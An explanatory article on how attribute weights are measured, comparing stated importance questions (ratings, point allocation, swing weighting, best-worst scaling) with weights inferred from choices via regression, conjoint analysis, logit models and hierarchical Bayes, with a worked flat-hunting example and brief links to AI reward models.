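# What people say matters to them and what their choices show: stated and inferred attribute importance

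## What an attribute weight is

An attribute weight is a number that expresses how much one property of an option counts, relative to its other properties, in a person's judgement of the whole option. Someone looking for a flat will usually care about the rent, the trip to work and the floor space, but rarely to the same degree, and weights quantify the differences. Decision analysts use them to compare designs or building sites, market researchers use them to predict how customers will react to new products, and psychologists use them to study judgement. All of them have to decide whether to ask people what matters to them or infer the weights from their choices.

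Stated and inferred weights can differ considerably. In *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), Green and Srinivasan describe a case in which MBA students, asked directly, ranked salary as the sixth most important factor. Conjoint analysis, a family of methods for estimating weights from people's responses to whole options, ranked it first. Green and Srinivasan give this as an example of the bias that arises when a question is socially sensitive, which is plausible, since few people like to say they are motivated by money. But there is also an explanation that doesn't assume the students were hiding their motives, and understanding it requires a precise definition of a weight.

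### The additive model

An *attribute* is a property on which options differ, such as rent. Psychologists who study judgement call it a "cue", and researchers who teach AI systems what to aim for call it a "feature". A *level* is an option's value on an attribute, such as a rent of $900. The *range* is the distance between the worst and best levels among the options under consideration.

In an invented example, a flat-hunter's utility (her overall liking for a flat) falls by 0.005 for every extra dollar of monthly rent and by 0.05 for every extra minute of commuting. It rises by 0.05 for every extra square metre. The flats on her list have rents from $900 to $1,500, commutes from 10 to 50 minutes and areas from 40 to 60 square metres.

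| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Utility per unit | Value of the whole range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,500 | $900 | −0.005 per dollar | 3 | 50% |
| Commute | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | −0.05 per minute | 2 | 33% |
| Floor area | 40 m² | 60 m² | +0.05 per m² | 1 | 17% |

The values in the fifth column come from multiplying. For example, the most expensive flat costs $600 more than the cheapest, and 600 × 0.005 is 3. The three ranges are worth 6 in total, and each attribute's weight is its share of that total.

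These weights belong to a formula that Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe as the standard model for evaluating options with several attributes:

U(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option and xⱼ is its level on attribute j. The function vⱼ turns that level into a score from 0 (the worst level) to 1 (the best level), and wⱼ is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1, so an option's total score ranges from 0 if it is worst on every attribute to 1 if it is best on every attribute.

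If any flat moves from the worst level to the best on one attribute and nothing else changes, its vⱼ rises from 0 to 1, so its total rises by exactly wⱼ. **A weight is therefore the value of moving from the worst level to the best on one attribute**, as a share of the combined value of making that move on every attribute.

Suppose the flat-hunter is comparing two flats. The first costs $1,050, is 40 minutes from work and has 55 square metres. Its scores are 0.75 for rent, 0.25 for the commute and 0.75 for area, which gives a total of 0.58. The second costs $1,350, is 15 minutes from work and has 50 square metres. Its scores are 0.25, 0.875 and 0.5, which gives a total of 0.50. She takes the first. The amount a single level adds to the total is called its *part-worth*. The part-worth of the $1,050 rent is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38.

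The percentages reflect rates of exchange between attributes. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. For the flat-hunter, a minute less commuting is worth $10 of rent, and so is an extra square metre. Her weights determine these rates only when combined with her ranges.

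The formula does not fit everyone's preferences. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more attributes, an additive form exists if and only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that a person's preferences over any group of attributes do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. The flat-hunter's preferences meet this condition, because she would pay $10 to save a minute whether the flat is small or large. If a flat above 55 square metres had room for a desk and let her work from home, the commute would matter less to her in a large flat than in a small one, and no single set of three weights would describe her preferences.

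An analyst can also make a subtler mistake with the scores vⱼ. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a function of yearly consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, and length from 0 to 50 years. Her preferences satisfy the independence condition, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks her which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, she would naturally answer 0.6. In the additive form, though, the halfway point is 0.447, because she would give up the same number of years (40 of her 50) to go from 0.2 to 0.447 as from 0.447 to 1. An analyst who builds an additive score from answers like 0.6 may rank lives in the wrong order, even though she answered honestly. This error arises before anyone asks her about weights.

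### Weight is not quite importance

In everyday speech, "importance" seems to belong to the attribute itself. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) give the example of a person who believes that money is always the most important consideration, in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* They also observe that people can usually rank attributes by importance without seeing any options, perhaps because they have a plausible set in mind.

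The weights in the formula correct for differences between the scales on which attributes are scored. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt give the example of a tenant who values a cut in rent from $300 to $280 (in 1970s prices) exactly as much as a cut in distance from 15 miles to 5. An analyst has scored each attribute separately from 0 to 100, and the rent cut earns 10 points while the distance cut earns 50. For the two improvements to count equally in the total, rent must have five times the weight of distance. Since this ratio adjusts for the mismatch in scales, it would be odd to conclude from it that the tenant cares five times as much about money as about travel.

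Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, makes the same point more generally: weight and score have to be interpreted together, because an attribute's effect on a judgement can show up in either. Doubling every rent score and halving the rent weight leaves each flat's total unchanged. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to a fixed scale of scores. One convention scores the worst level 0 and the best 1, which ties the weight to the range between them. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* gives the resulting rule that a wider range should bring a greater weight, other things being equal.

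Three schools of researchers use nearly the same weighted sum but disagree about how much psychological meaning the weights have. Shanteau quotes Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who developed much of the formal theory, as insisting that "scaling constants do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes". In their tradition, analysts find the constants by adjusting pairs of options until the person has no preference between them. In behavioural decision theory, people rate how important each attribute is, and researchers treat the ratings as weights. In social judgement theory, researchers fit a regression to a person's judgements of many cases and interpret the coefficients as the importance the person places on each cue.

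The first tradition objects to asking how important an attribute is without specifying its range. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call the question inadequately defined and add that importance weights assigned without regard to range have no mathematical definition. They report that their students say they understand this but go back to intuitive importance as soon as they meet an attribute they think they know. Green and Srinivasan note that a person asked "How important is price?" may be thinking of all the prices they have ever met, while the researcher is thinking of the three prices in the study. They cite Srinivasan's remedy of defining importance as the value of getting from the least preferred level to the most preferred one, which is the same as wⱼ.

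So the MBA students' stated rankings may differ from their conjoint results only because the two measure different things. If the options in the conjoint exercise differed widely in salary, salary could well come first there and still rank sixth in a student's general sense of what matters.

According to Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), much of the confusion in the field comes from mixing up meanings like these. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, they found a lack of validity among the ten most common ways of measuring attribute importance. They argue that a key reason is that importance has several dimensions and different methods measure different ones. When they sorted the methods by dimension and re-examined existing research, those meant to measure the same dimension did converge. Because they did the sorting themselves, the explanation is promising but not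 settled, though it fits the conceptual problem well.

### Stated and inferred weights

A *stated weight* is the importance that a person reports for an attribute when asked. If the flat-hunter spreads 100 points over rent, commute and area, those points are her stated weights. An *inferred weight* is an estimate of an attribute's importance based on her choices among whole flats or her ratings of them, usually made with a statistical model. Green and Srinivasan call the stated approach compositional, because it builds a person's preferences from the parts, and the inferred approach decompositional, because it breaks down reactions to the whole.

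Weights are stated when a person describes her priorities and inferred when they are calculated from her reactions to complete options. This difference is easy to confuse with the gap between what people say they would buy and what they do buy, which concerns whole purchases and appears when money changes hands. Stated and inferred weights can differ with no money involved. If a respondent in a conjoint study rates sixteen flats that do not exist, the weights calculated from her ratings are still inferred. A tenant who describes her priorities a few hours after signing a lease is still giving stated weights.

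The same contrast arises in the design of AI systems. A reward function is the numerical score that developers train a system to increase. A linear one multiplies each feature of an outcome by a coefficient and adds up the results, as the flat-hunter's utility does with dollars, minutes and square metres. Developers who ask people which features should count, and how heavily, are asking for stated weights, so they too face the question of how closely the answers match what people would choose. They also face the problem of units, because they can turn "Half of it is rent" into a coefficient per dollar only if they know that the speaker had a $600 range of rents in mind.

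For real people, stated and inferred weights both have known faults, so neither can serve as the true weights. The flat-hunter has true weights only because she is an invented example whose utility was specified in advance.

Socially awkward attributes, ambiguous questions and double counting can all distort stated weights. In Green and Srinivasan's example of double counting, a car study asks separately about gas mileage and economy, so each gets its own points even though they are largely the same thing. A person looking at a complete car may notice the overlap.

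People's choices can depart from what serves them, although economists have long relied on choices because they show what people do. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five circumstances that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that play out over time. Renting a flat can involve all five. If a tenant with a long commute renews her lease because she never got round to looking elsewhere, a model fitted to that choice would overestimate how much she likes long commutes.

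Inferred weights also depend on the task they are inferred from. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* compares two tasks in which people respond to whole options. In choice, they pick one option, and in *matching*, they adjust one option until it is exactly as good as another. Preferences inferred from choice favour the option that is better on the most prominent attribute more strongly than those inferred from matching.

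The best-known demonstration uses gambles, whose attributes are the chances of winning and losing and the amounts at stake. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time, and 87% of the time when they had chosen the first. Earlier work by the same pair suggests that this happened because probabilities mainly drove people's choices, while the amounts of money mainly drove their prices. The weights therefore depended on whether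 people were choosing or pricing. Slovic cautions that a mismatch between prices and choices does not make choice the "true" preference and pricing the biased one.

Slovic describes three views of values, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first is that values exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, with some error. Stated and inferred weights are then two imperfect measurements of one quantity, and it makes sense to ask which is closer. The second is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, so the stated weight should be the more accurate one. The third is that people construct their values, at least in part, while answering, so there may be no single quantity for either weight to match. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view.

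He is probably right about unfamiliar gambles. Economists tried for years to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes and tighter controls, and mostly failed. But Slovic reports that two teams eventually succeeded, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has rented four flats in the same city, and regretted something about each, may have much firmer weights when choosing a fifth than a gambler has when looking at a bet for the first time.

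## How people are asked what matters to them

Most stated weights come from some version of the *self-explicated method*. A person answers questions about one attribute at a time, and an analyst combines the answers into a score for any option, including options the person has never seen. Because people never have to consider a whole product at once, researchers can use the method with long lists of attributes. But the results depend heavily on how researchers ask about importance, and they can ask in several ways.

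### Rate, weight, multiply, add

The respondent first rates how desirable each level of an attribute is, usually from 0 to 10. The analyst rescales her ratings so that her favourite level of every attribute gets 10 and her least favourite gets 0. She then says how important each attribute is, and the analyst rescales those answers so that they add up to 100. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, give the formula for the next step:

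P = W × D / 10

Here D is the desirability of a level, W is the importance of its attribute and P is the part-worth of that level. An option's score is the sum of its part-worths.

Suppose the flat-hunter's desirability ratings rise evenly from the worst level to the best, as her utility does. Suppose also that an analyst asks her to divide 100 points among the three attributes according to their importance, and she gives 40 to rent, 30 to the commute and 30 to floor area. The flat that costs $1,050, is 40 minutes from work and has 55 square metres gets desirability ratings of 7.5, 2.5 and 7.5. Its part-worths are 30, 7.5 and 22.5, for a total of 60. The flat at $1,350, with its shorter commute, gets about 51, so the cheaper flat scores higher, as it did on her utility.

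Her self-explicated scores won't always rank flats in the same order as her utility. Her points imply that an extra square metre is worth $22.50 of rent, but it is worth only $10 according to her utility. If she chooses between 60 square metres for $1,200 and 50 square metres for $1,050, with equal commutes, the larger flat's self-explicated score is 5 points higher. But the smaller flat gives her more utility, because the extra space is worth $100 to her and costs $150.

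The desirability ratings can also be inaccurate. Green and Srinivasan point out that people who rate cars doing 20, 30 and 40 miles per gallon may give the middle one a 5 just because it is in the middle, even if going from 20 to 30 matters more to them than going from 30 to 40. They add that when attributes usually occur together, people find it hard to rate one while holding the rest equal. A tenant may be unable to think of a very low rent without wondering what is wrong with the flat. And because she never rates a complete flat, her answers can't show that a commute matters less to her when there is room for a desk.

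### Five ways to ask about importance

*Measurement of preferences with self-explicated approaches* (Schlereth, Eckert and colleagues, 2014) classifies methods of asking people what matters to them by whether respondents have to trade attributes off against each other, which *direct rating* doesn't require. *An empirical test of six stated importance measures* (Chrzan and Golovashkina, 2006) reports a survey of 1,284 American diners about ten attributes of casual restaurants, such as the taste of the food and a prompt greeting. Each diner completed two of six question formats, assigned at random. In the rating format, diners rated every attribute on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "critically important". An analyst can turn such ratings into weights by dividing each one by their total.

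Ratings tend to bunch near the top, because respondents can call one thing important without rating anything else lower. Only 19% of the diners' answers fell on the two lowest points, although the researchers had used extreme wording for the highest point to discourage bunching. Almost 8% of diners gave all ten attributes the same rating. The scale also lacks a proper zero, so if "not at all important" counts as 1, an attribute that nobody cares about still gets some weight.

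The flat-hunter answered a *constant-sum allocation* question. She can't give more points to rent without taking them from another attribute, and her points are already percentages. But Netzer and Srinivasan think that even the most diligent respondent struggles to divide a fixed total among ten or more attributes. About 8% of Chrzan and Golovashkina's diners gave every attribute ten points, so a fixed total doesn't guarantee an informative answer.

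People also tend to give round numbers. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 people, mostly students, weighed two to five attributes of jobs relevant to their own situation. When participants could assign any numbers, 35% used only multiples of ten, and another 33% used only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Rounding explains little of the flat-hunter's answer, though, because her utility implies weights of 50, 33 and 17, which would round to 50, 30 and 20.

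*Ranking* does away with numbers altogether. The respondent puts the attributes in order, and the analyst supplies the weights. One common formula gives the attribute in position i, out of n attributes, the weight

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

These are the average weights across all the sets of weights that fit the order. With three attributes, they are 61%, 28% and 11%. The flat-hunter would get those weights if she ranked rent first, the commute second and area third, but so would someone with the same ranking who cared about almost nothing except rent, or who could barely separate the three. Ranking a long list is also tiring. Chrzan and Golovashkina used a related method, the *Q-sort*, in which people choose the most important attribute, the next two, the least important and the two just above that, leaving four in the middle.

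In *swing weighting*, the respondent imagines an option that is at its worst level on every attribute. The flat-hunter would picture a flat that costs $1,500, is 50 minutes from work and has 40 square metres. She picks the attribute she would most like to move to its best level and gives that improvement 100 points. She then gives the next most desirable improvement fewer points, and continues down the list. If she answered in line with her utility, she would give about 100, 67 and 33 points. Dividing each by their sum of 200 recovers the weights of 50%, 33% and 17%.

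In swing weighting, 62% of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants used only multiples of ten. They suspect that many participants were expressing an order rather than the sizes of the improvements. In their example, someone gives 100 and 80 to two attributes, then adds a 50 when there is a third, so the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest rises from 1.25 to 2 only because the list got longer. The starting number also matters. In another procedure, called SMART, people give the least important improvement 10 points and work upwards. Among participants with three attributes, the largest weight was on average 5.5 times the smallest under SMART and 2.8 times under swing weighting, though both procedures are supposed to measure the same thing.

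*Best-worst scaling*, also known as maximum difference scaling, uses only choices between attributes. The diners saw ten sets of four attributes and picked the most and least important in each. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each attribute a score. Attributes with higher scores are more likely to be picked as most important and less likely to be picked as least important. An attribute's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so an attribute that scores 2 points higher than another has about 7.4 times its weight.

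This format prevents people from calling everything equally important, but it tends to exaggerate differences. The model estimates the size of a difference largely from how consistently someone chooses. If a diner chooses taste over prompt greeting every time, she may care far more about taste, or she may care slightly more and be very sure of it. With only three attributes, the format reduces to a ranking.

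The restaurant survey shows how much the question format can widen or narrow the differences between weights. To allow comparison, the table converts the average scores for two attributes into shares of the total for all ten.

| Format | Taste of food | Prompt greeting | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 38 seconds |
| Q-sort | 14% | 6% | 2.3 | 75 seconds |
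| Constant sum | 23% | 4% | 5.5 | 89 seconds |
| Best-worst | 35% | 1% | 38 | 171 seconds |

In all six of Chrzan and Golovashkina's formats, taste came first and cleanliness second or third, and average importance correlated at 0.87 or above between every pair of formats. An analyst who only wants to know which attributes matter most can therefore probably use any of them. The choice of format matters if the analyst needs to know how much money a better meal is worth, because ratios of 1.5 and 38 would lead to very different decisions about the menu.

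### Removing unacceptable options first

All these formats assume that enough of one good thing can make up for too little of another. In 1988 V. Srinivasan proposed a procedure that drops this assumption for the first part of the decision. Studies had suggested that people choosing between products often first reject any with a feature they find intolerable, then weigh up the rest.

In the first stage of Srinivasan's procedure, respondents name any levels they find totally unacceptable, and the analyst eliminates every option that has one. In the second stage, the analyst calculates a self-explicated score for each remaining option. Srinivasan defines an attribute's importance as the value of going from its least to its most preferred level. The part-worth formula requires this definition because the importance weight, W, is the difference between the part-worths of those two levels, whatever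 the respondent had in mind when she answered.

Suppose the flat-hunter says that any commute over 45 minutes is unacceptable. The analyst must then discard a 60-square-metre flat for $900 that is 50 minutes from work, even though its utility for her would be 0.67, higher than the 0.58 of the flat she took earlier. Either her utility leaves out something real, such as a nursery that closes at six, or she has overstated her dislike of long journeys.

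The second possibility is common enough to worry about. Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988) report in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* that people who had declared certain levels "unacceptable" often ignored those declarations when they judged complete options containing them. The wording of the instructions also made a difference. An exaggerated rating only shifts an option's score, but an exaggerated cutoff removes the option before anyone can weigh its merits. An analyst would therefore be wise to check each cutoff by asking about an otherwise attractive option that fails it.

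### The adaptive procedure

Netzer and Srinivasan wanted to keep the trade-offs of constant-sum allocation without making people divide points among a dozen attributes. They ask about two attributes at a time and let a computer choose the pairs. Twelve attributes make 66 possible pairs, far more than most people have the patience for, so they use an initial ranking to reduce the number.

After rating the desirability of the levels, the respondent ranks the attributes by how much she values moving from her least preferred level to her most preferred. If there are ten or more attributes, she first sorts them into a more important and a less important group. She then answers three questions that compare the first-ranked attribute with the last, the first with the middle, and the middle with the last. In each, she uses a slider to divide 100 points between two improvements, such as cutting the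 rent from $1,500 to $900 and cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 10.

#### From answers to weights

A split of 75 to 25 means that one improvement is worth three times the other. Each answer is therefore a ratio of two weights, and taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log Wₐ − log W_b = log(points for a / points for b)

The program fixes the weight of the top-ranked attribute and estimates the logarithms of the other weights by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the squared disagreements with the answers. It then converts the logarithms back to weights and rescales them to add up to 100. If somebody splits the points 100 to 0, the program treats the answer as 97.5 to 2.5 to avoid dividing by zero.

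In an invented case, another tenant with the same list of flats splits her points 60 to 40 between rent and commute, 70 to 30 between commute and area, and 75 to 25 between rent and area. The first two answers imply that rent is worth 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5 times as much as area, but the third implies 3 times. Least squares adjusts each ratio by about 5% to make them consistent, which gives weights of 49.5% for rent, 34.8% for the commute and 15.7% for area.

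Her inconsistency shows how precise her answers are. With rent fixed, there are three answers but only two unknown weights, so the disagreement among the answers gives an estimate of their random error, which is used to calculate the standard errors of the weights. If σ is the standard error of log W, the standard error of W is approximately 2.3 × W × σ, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. On a scale where rent is 100, her commute gets 70 with a standard error of about 5, and area gets 32 with a standard error of about 2. These standard errors are very rough because they rest on one surplus answer. A single round of ratings or points has no surplus answers, so its random error can't be estimated this way.

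#### Choosing the next pair

The first three questions give weights for the top, middle and bottom attributes. The program provisionally places the others on straight lines between them, according to rank. These guesses can be wrong, but the ranking limits the damage, since an attribute ranked between two others should have a weight between theirs. In the worst case, every attribute in an interval is really level with the top one or with the bottom one, and the errors add up to

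(W_top − W_bottom) × (number of attributes in between) / 2

The program next explores the interval where this number is largest. Netzer and Srinivasan describe one respondent in a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes. Her first three answers gave resolution a weight of 21.36, battery life 8.48 and video clips 0.70. Four attributes lay between resolution and battery life, so the worst possible error there was 12.88 × 4 / 2, or about 25.8. Five lay between battery life and video clips, so the worst possible error there was 7.78 × 5 / 2, or about 19.5.

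The program therefore opened the upper interval and selected price, the attribute in the middle. She compared resolution with price and price with battery life, and the program re-estimated all four weights from her five answers. One new comparison would have been enough to estimate the weight of price, but the second provided the redundancy needed for the standard errors. In the next round, the lower interval had the largest possible error, so the program opened it.

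The paired questions continue until the respondent has answered a preset number or no remaining interval is worth opening. The program opens an interval only if the gap between its top and bottom weights, divided by the standard error of that gap, is above a cutoff set by the researcher. Attributes that never appear in a pair keep their interpolated weights. In the camera study, people answered an average of 17.8 paired questions.

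Relative to their average, the adaptive weights were about twice as spread out as weights from seven-point ratings, and they predicted choices better. The paired answers were consistent with each other, with an average adjusted R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Only 11% contradicted the respondent's ranking, and most of these came late in the survey, when the two attributes were nearly tied.

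Netzer and Srinivasan take the close fit as justification for treating the answers as true ratios. The fit is good evidence that people answer consistently, but someone who habitually turns small leads into 60 to 40 and big ones into 90 to 10 could also be consistent without giving true ratios. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found a similar pattern with a different paired method, in which people chose phrases such as "strongly more important". That phrase stood for a ratio of 5 in one group and 2.33 in another. The groups used it about equally often, in 22% and 18% of answers, which suggests that they paid little attention to the numbers. A slider that shows the points may do better, since people can't rely on phrases instead of the numbers.

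### What a well-formed question specifies

The question "How important is floor area?" leaves the respondent to supply almost all the details. A usable question must specify the two levels being compared, such as 40 and 60 square metres, and those levels should come from the options under consideration. If a 90-square-metre flat is added to the list, the old answer no longer applies. The question must also specify what the improvement is being weighed against and that everything else stays the same. The attributes must not overlap, or the respondent will count the same benefit twice. Respondents also need to know what the numbers mean, because someone who gives an attribute 80 points only to rank it second is not reporting a ratio.

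An analyst might tell the flat-hunter, "Imagine a flat that costs $1,500 a month, is 50 minutes from work and has 40 square metres. You could cut the rent to $900 or increase the space to 60 square metres, with nothing else changing. Divide 100 points between these two improvements. If one is worth twice as much to you as the other, give it twice as many points." An answer that matched her utility would be 75 for the rent and 25 for the space. Her original allocation of 40 and 30, rescaled to total 100, is 57 and 43.

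## How weights are inferred from choices

An analyst can also estimate the flat-hunter's weights without asking her about attributes. She reacts to whole flats, and the analyst looks for the weights that best explain her reactions. The estimation method depends on whether she rates flats one at a time or chooses between them.

### Regression on ratings

In *policy capturing*, a person judges a long series of cases and a researcher fits a regression to the judgements. The same procedure also goes by the name "judgment analysis", as Stewart (2022) points out. If the flat-hunter rated 60 flats from 0 to 100, the researcher would fit

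rating = b₀ + b₁ × rent + b₂ × commute + b₃ × area + e

The constant is b₀, and e is the part of a rating that the other terms don't explain. Each of the other coefficients is the change in the predicted rating when its attribute rises by one unit and the other attributes stay the same. If b₁ is −0.05 and b₂ is −0.5, one less minute of commuting is worth $10 of rent, which matches her utility.

The sizes of the coefficients depend on the units, so b₂ isn't ten times as important as b₁. Researchers often standardize the coefficients to make them comparable, but standardized coefficients depend on which cases the person judged. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports an experiment in which 14 people judged cases under three patterns of correlation among the cues. Their standardized coefficients changed significantly from one pattern to another, while their raw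 coefficients did not. It is therefore safer to estimate the raw coefficients and then multiply each by a range that the analyst has chosen deliberately.

### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis applies the same idea to options that the researcher designs. In the *full-profile* version, every option has a level on every attribute. Three rents, three commutes and three floor areas make 27 possible flats, but the researcher can choose as few as nine in which the attributes are uncorrelated. The flat-hunter rates or ranks the nine, and the researcher estimates a part-worth for each level, typically by least squares. The estimates can show that cutting a commute from 50 minutes to 30 matters more to her than cutting it from 30 to 10.

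The usual designs do not allow for interactions between attributes, such as when a desk makes a long commute more bearable. An analyst can add them, but Green and Srinivasan cite evidence that models with interactions often predict worse, because the added realism doesn't make up for the error from estimating more numbers from the same answers.

#### From part-worths to importance

To get an attribute's importance, the analyst divides the range of its part-worths by the sum of the ranges for all attributes:

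importance of j = (highest part-worth of j − lowest part-worth of j) / (sum of these differences over all attributes)

Only differences between part-worths within the same attribute are meaningful, because each attribute's zero point is arbitrary. In an example from Sawtooth Software's *The Basics of Interpreting Conjoint Utilities*, one brand and the colour red both have a part-worth of 20, but the respondent doesn't necessarily find them equally desirable.

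The table shows the part-worths that a perfect conjoint study would find for the flat-hunter. The last column shows the results if the study included no rent above $1,200.

| Attribute | Part-worths, worst to best | Range | Importance | Importance with rents of $900 to $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0, 1.5, 3 | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| Commute | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 33% | 44% |
| Floor area | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 17% | 22% |

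The commute overtakes rent in importance even though her preferences are the same. Sawtooth Software's *Importances*, part of the documentation for its conjoint programs, advises caution with importance scores for this reason.

The number of levels an attribute has also affects its estimated importance, although by definition it shouldn't. Green and Srinivasan describe experiments that kept the highest and lowest prices the same but added two intermediate prices to the original three, which raised the importance of price by seven percentage points. They suggest that people may pay more attention to an attribute when it has more levels. Random error can also inflate importance. If someone doesn't care about an attribute, its estimated part-worths will still differ slightly by chance, so their range will be above zero.

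### The logit model

In *choice-based conjoint*, the flat-hunter simply picks the flat she prefers. The analyst assumes that her choices are partly random and that the probability of choosing flat A over flat B depends on the difference in their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

This is the *logit* model. Two flats with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility advantage of 1 raises the better flat's chance to 73%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 88%.

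Suppose flat A costs $1,200, is 20 minutes from work and has 40 square metres, while flat B costs $1,000, is 40 minutes away and has 45 square metres. Compared with B, flat A loses 1 point of utility for the extra $200, gains 1 for the 20 minutes saved and loses 0.25 for the missing 5 square metres. A's utility is 0.25 points lower than B's, so the flat-hunter picks A about 44% of the time.

An analyst works backwards from the choices to the coefficients. For any set of coefficients, the formula gives the probability of each choice. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole series, and the analyst looks for the coefficients that make this product as high as possible. When there are more than two flats to choose from, the probability of choosing a given flat is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the flats on offer.

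AI developers use the same formula, which they usually call the Bradley–Terry model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare two responses and say which is better. Developers then train a reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two responses predicts the choice. Xing (2026) explains in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the Bradley–Terry model treats a nearly even split in people's choices as evidence that the two rewards are nearly equal.

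### Why a handful of answers isn't enough

An inferred weight is an estimate, and for one person it can be a poor one. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, sets out what determines the standard error of a regression coefficient b:

SE(b) = (s_Y / s_X) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − R²_X) × (m − k − 1))]

Here s_Y is the standard deviation of the ratings, and s_X is the standard deviation of the attribute. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the equation explains, and R²_X is the share of the variation in this attribute that the other attributes predict. The person has judged m cases, each described by k attributes.

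The formula shows that weights are estimated less precisely when attributes are correlated. If the commute and floor area predict 75% of the variation in rent, the standard error of the rent coefficient is twice what it would be if they predicted none. Cheap flats tend to be small or far away, so the flat-hunter's past leases would be a poor guide to how she trades off money against space. Designing the set of flats she chooses from can remove most of the correlation.

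The number of cases matters just as much. Beckstead re-examines a study in which seven expert livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs. The researchers concluded that the judges used an average of 10.1 of the 11 cues when rating 128 written descriptions, but only 0.9 when making 16 judgements from photographs. They attributed the drop to correlations among the cues in the photographs. But Beckstead calculated that many cues were more strongly related to the ratings in the photograph task, and were not statistically significant there because there were so few judgements. An analyst who treats a non-significant coefficient as zero can therefore easily conclude that someone ignores an attribute they care about.

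Beckstead cites recommendations of at least 50 cases, and preferably 80 or 90. According to Green and Srinivasan, the average commercial conjoint study in the 1980s had respondents evaluate only 16 options, with eight attributes at three levels each. Each attribute then requires two part-worths, measured relative to its third level, so with the constant the equation has 17 unknowns, one more than the number of evaluations.

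People are not perfectly consistent either. *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique* (Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.78 between people's first and repeated judgements of the same cases. Only 164 of 955 studies reported such a figure, and researchers with poor results may have been less likely to report them. For conjoint analysis, Green and Srinivasan give a median reliability of about 0.75. If two sets of part-worths from the same person correlate at 0.75 because of random error, even a perfect description of that person's true part-worths would correlate with either set at only about 0.87, the square root of 0.75, so some disagreement between stated and inferred weights is inevitable.

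### Borrowing from the group

*Hierarchical estimation* makes up for a shortage of answers by using other people's. The analyst assumes that individual coefficients vary around a group average, usually in a bell curve, and estimates the curve and everyone's coefficients together. For a single coefficient, the result is approximately

estimate = c × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − c) × (the group average), where c = V / (V + s²)

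V is the variance of the true coefficients across people, and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate.

In an invented example, a renter's choices imply a commute coefficient of −0.09 per minute, with a standard error of 0.04. The group average is −0.05, and the standard deviation across people is 0.02. The weight on her individual estimate, c, is therefore 0.2, and the hierarchical estimate is −0.058, much closer to the group average than to the estimate from her choices alone. If she made enough choices to cut the standard error to 0.01, c would be 0.8 and the hierarchical estimate would be −0.082.

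Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, apply the method to a study of 946 bank customers. Each customer made 13 to 17 choices between two credit cards that differed on only two attributes. No customer compared cards on all seven attributes, so the researchers could not have estimated a complete set of part-worths for any customer separately. The hierarchical model filled the gaps using patterns in the group. For example, customers who especially valued a low annual fee also tended to mind out-of-state banks less (the correlation between the two part-worths was 0.80), so a customer's choices about fees also affected the estimate of how she felt about out-of-state banks.

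There is good evidence that hierarchical Bayes estimation works when the model's assumptions are roughly right. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* reports that the method could still estimate individual part-worths after the researchers randomly deleted so many answers that least squares was impossible. In *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002) simulated consumers with known part-worths. The hierarchical model recovered individual part-worths well, even when the consumers fell into distinct groups instead of a single bell curve. Models fitted to each consumer separately *overfitted*, meaning that their estimates partly reflected random error rather than preferences. But the simulated consumers all used an additive formula, which real people may not do.

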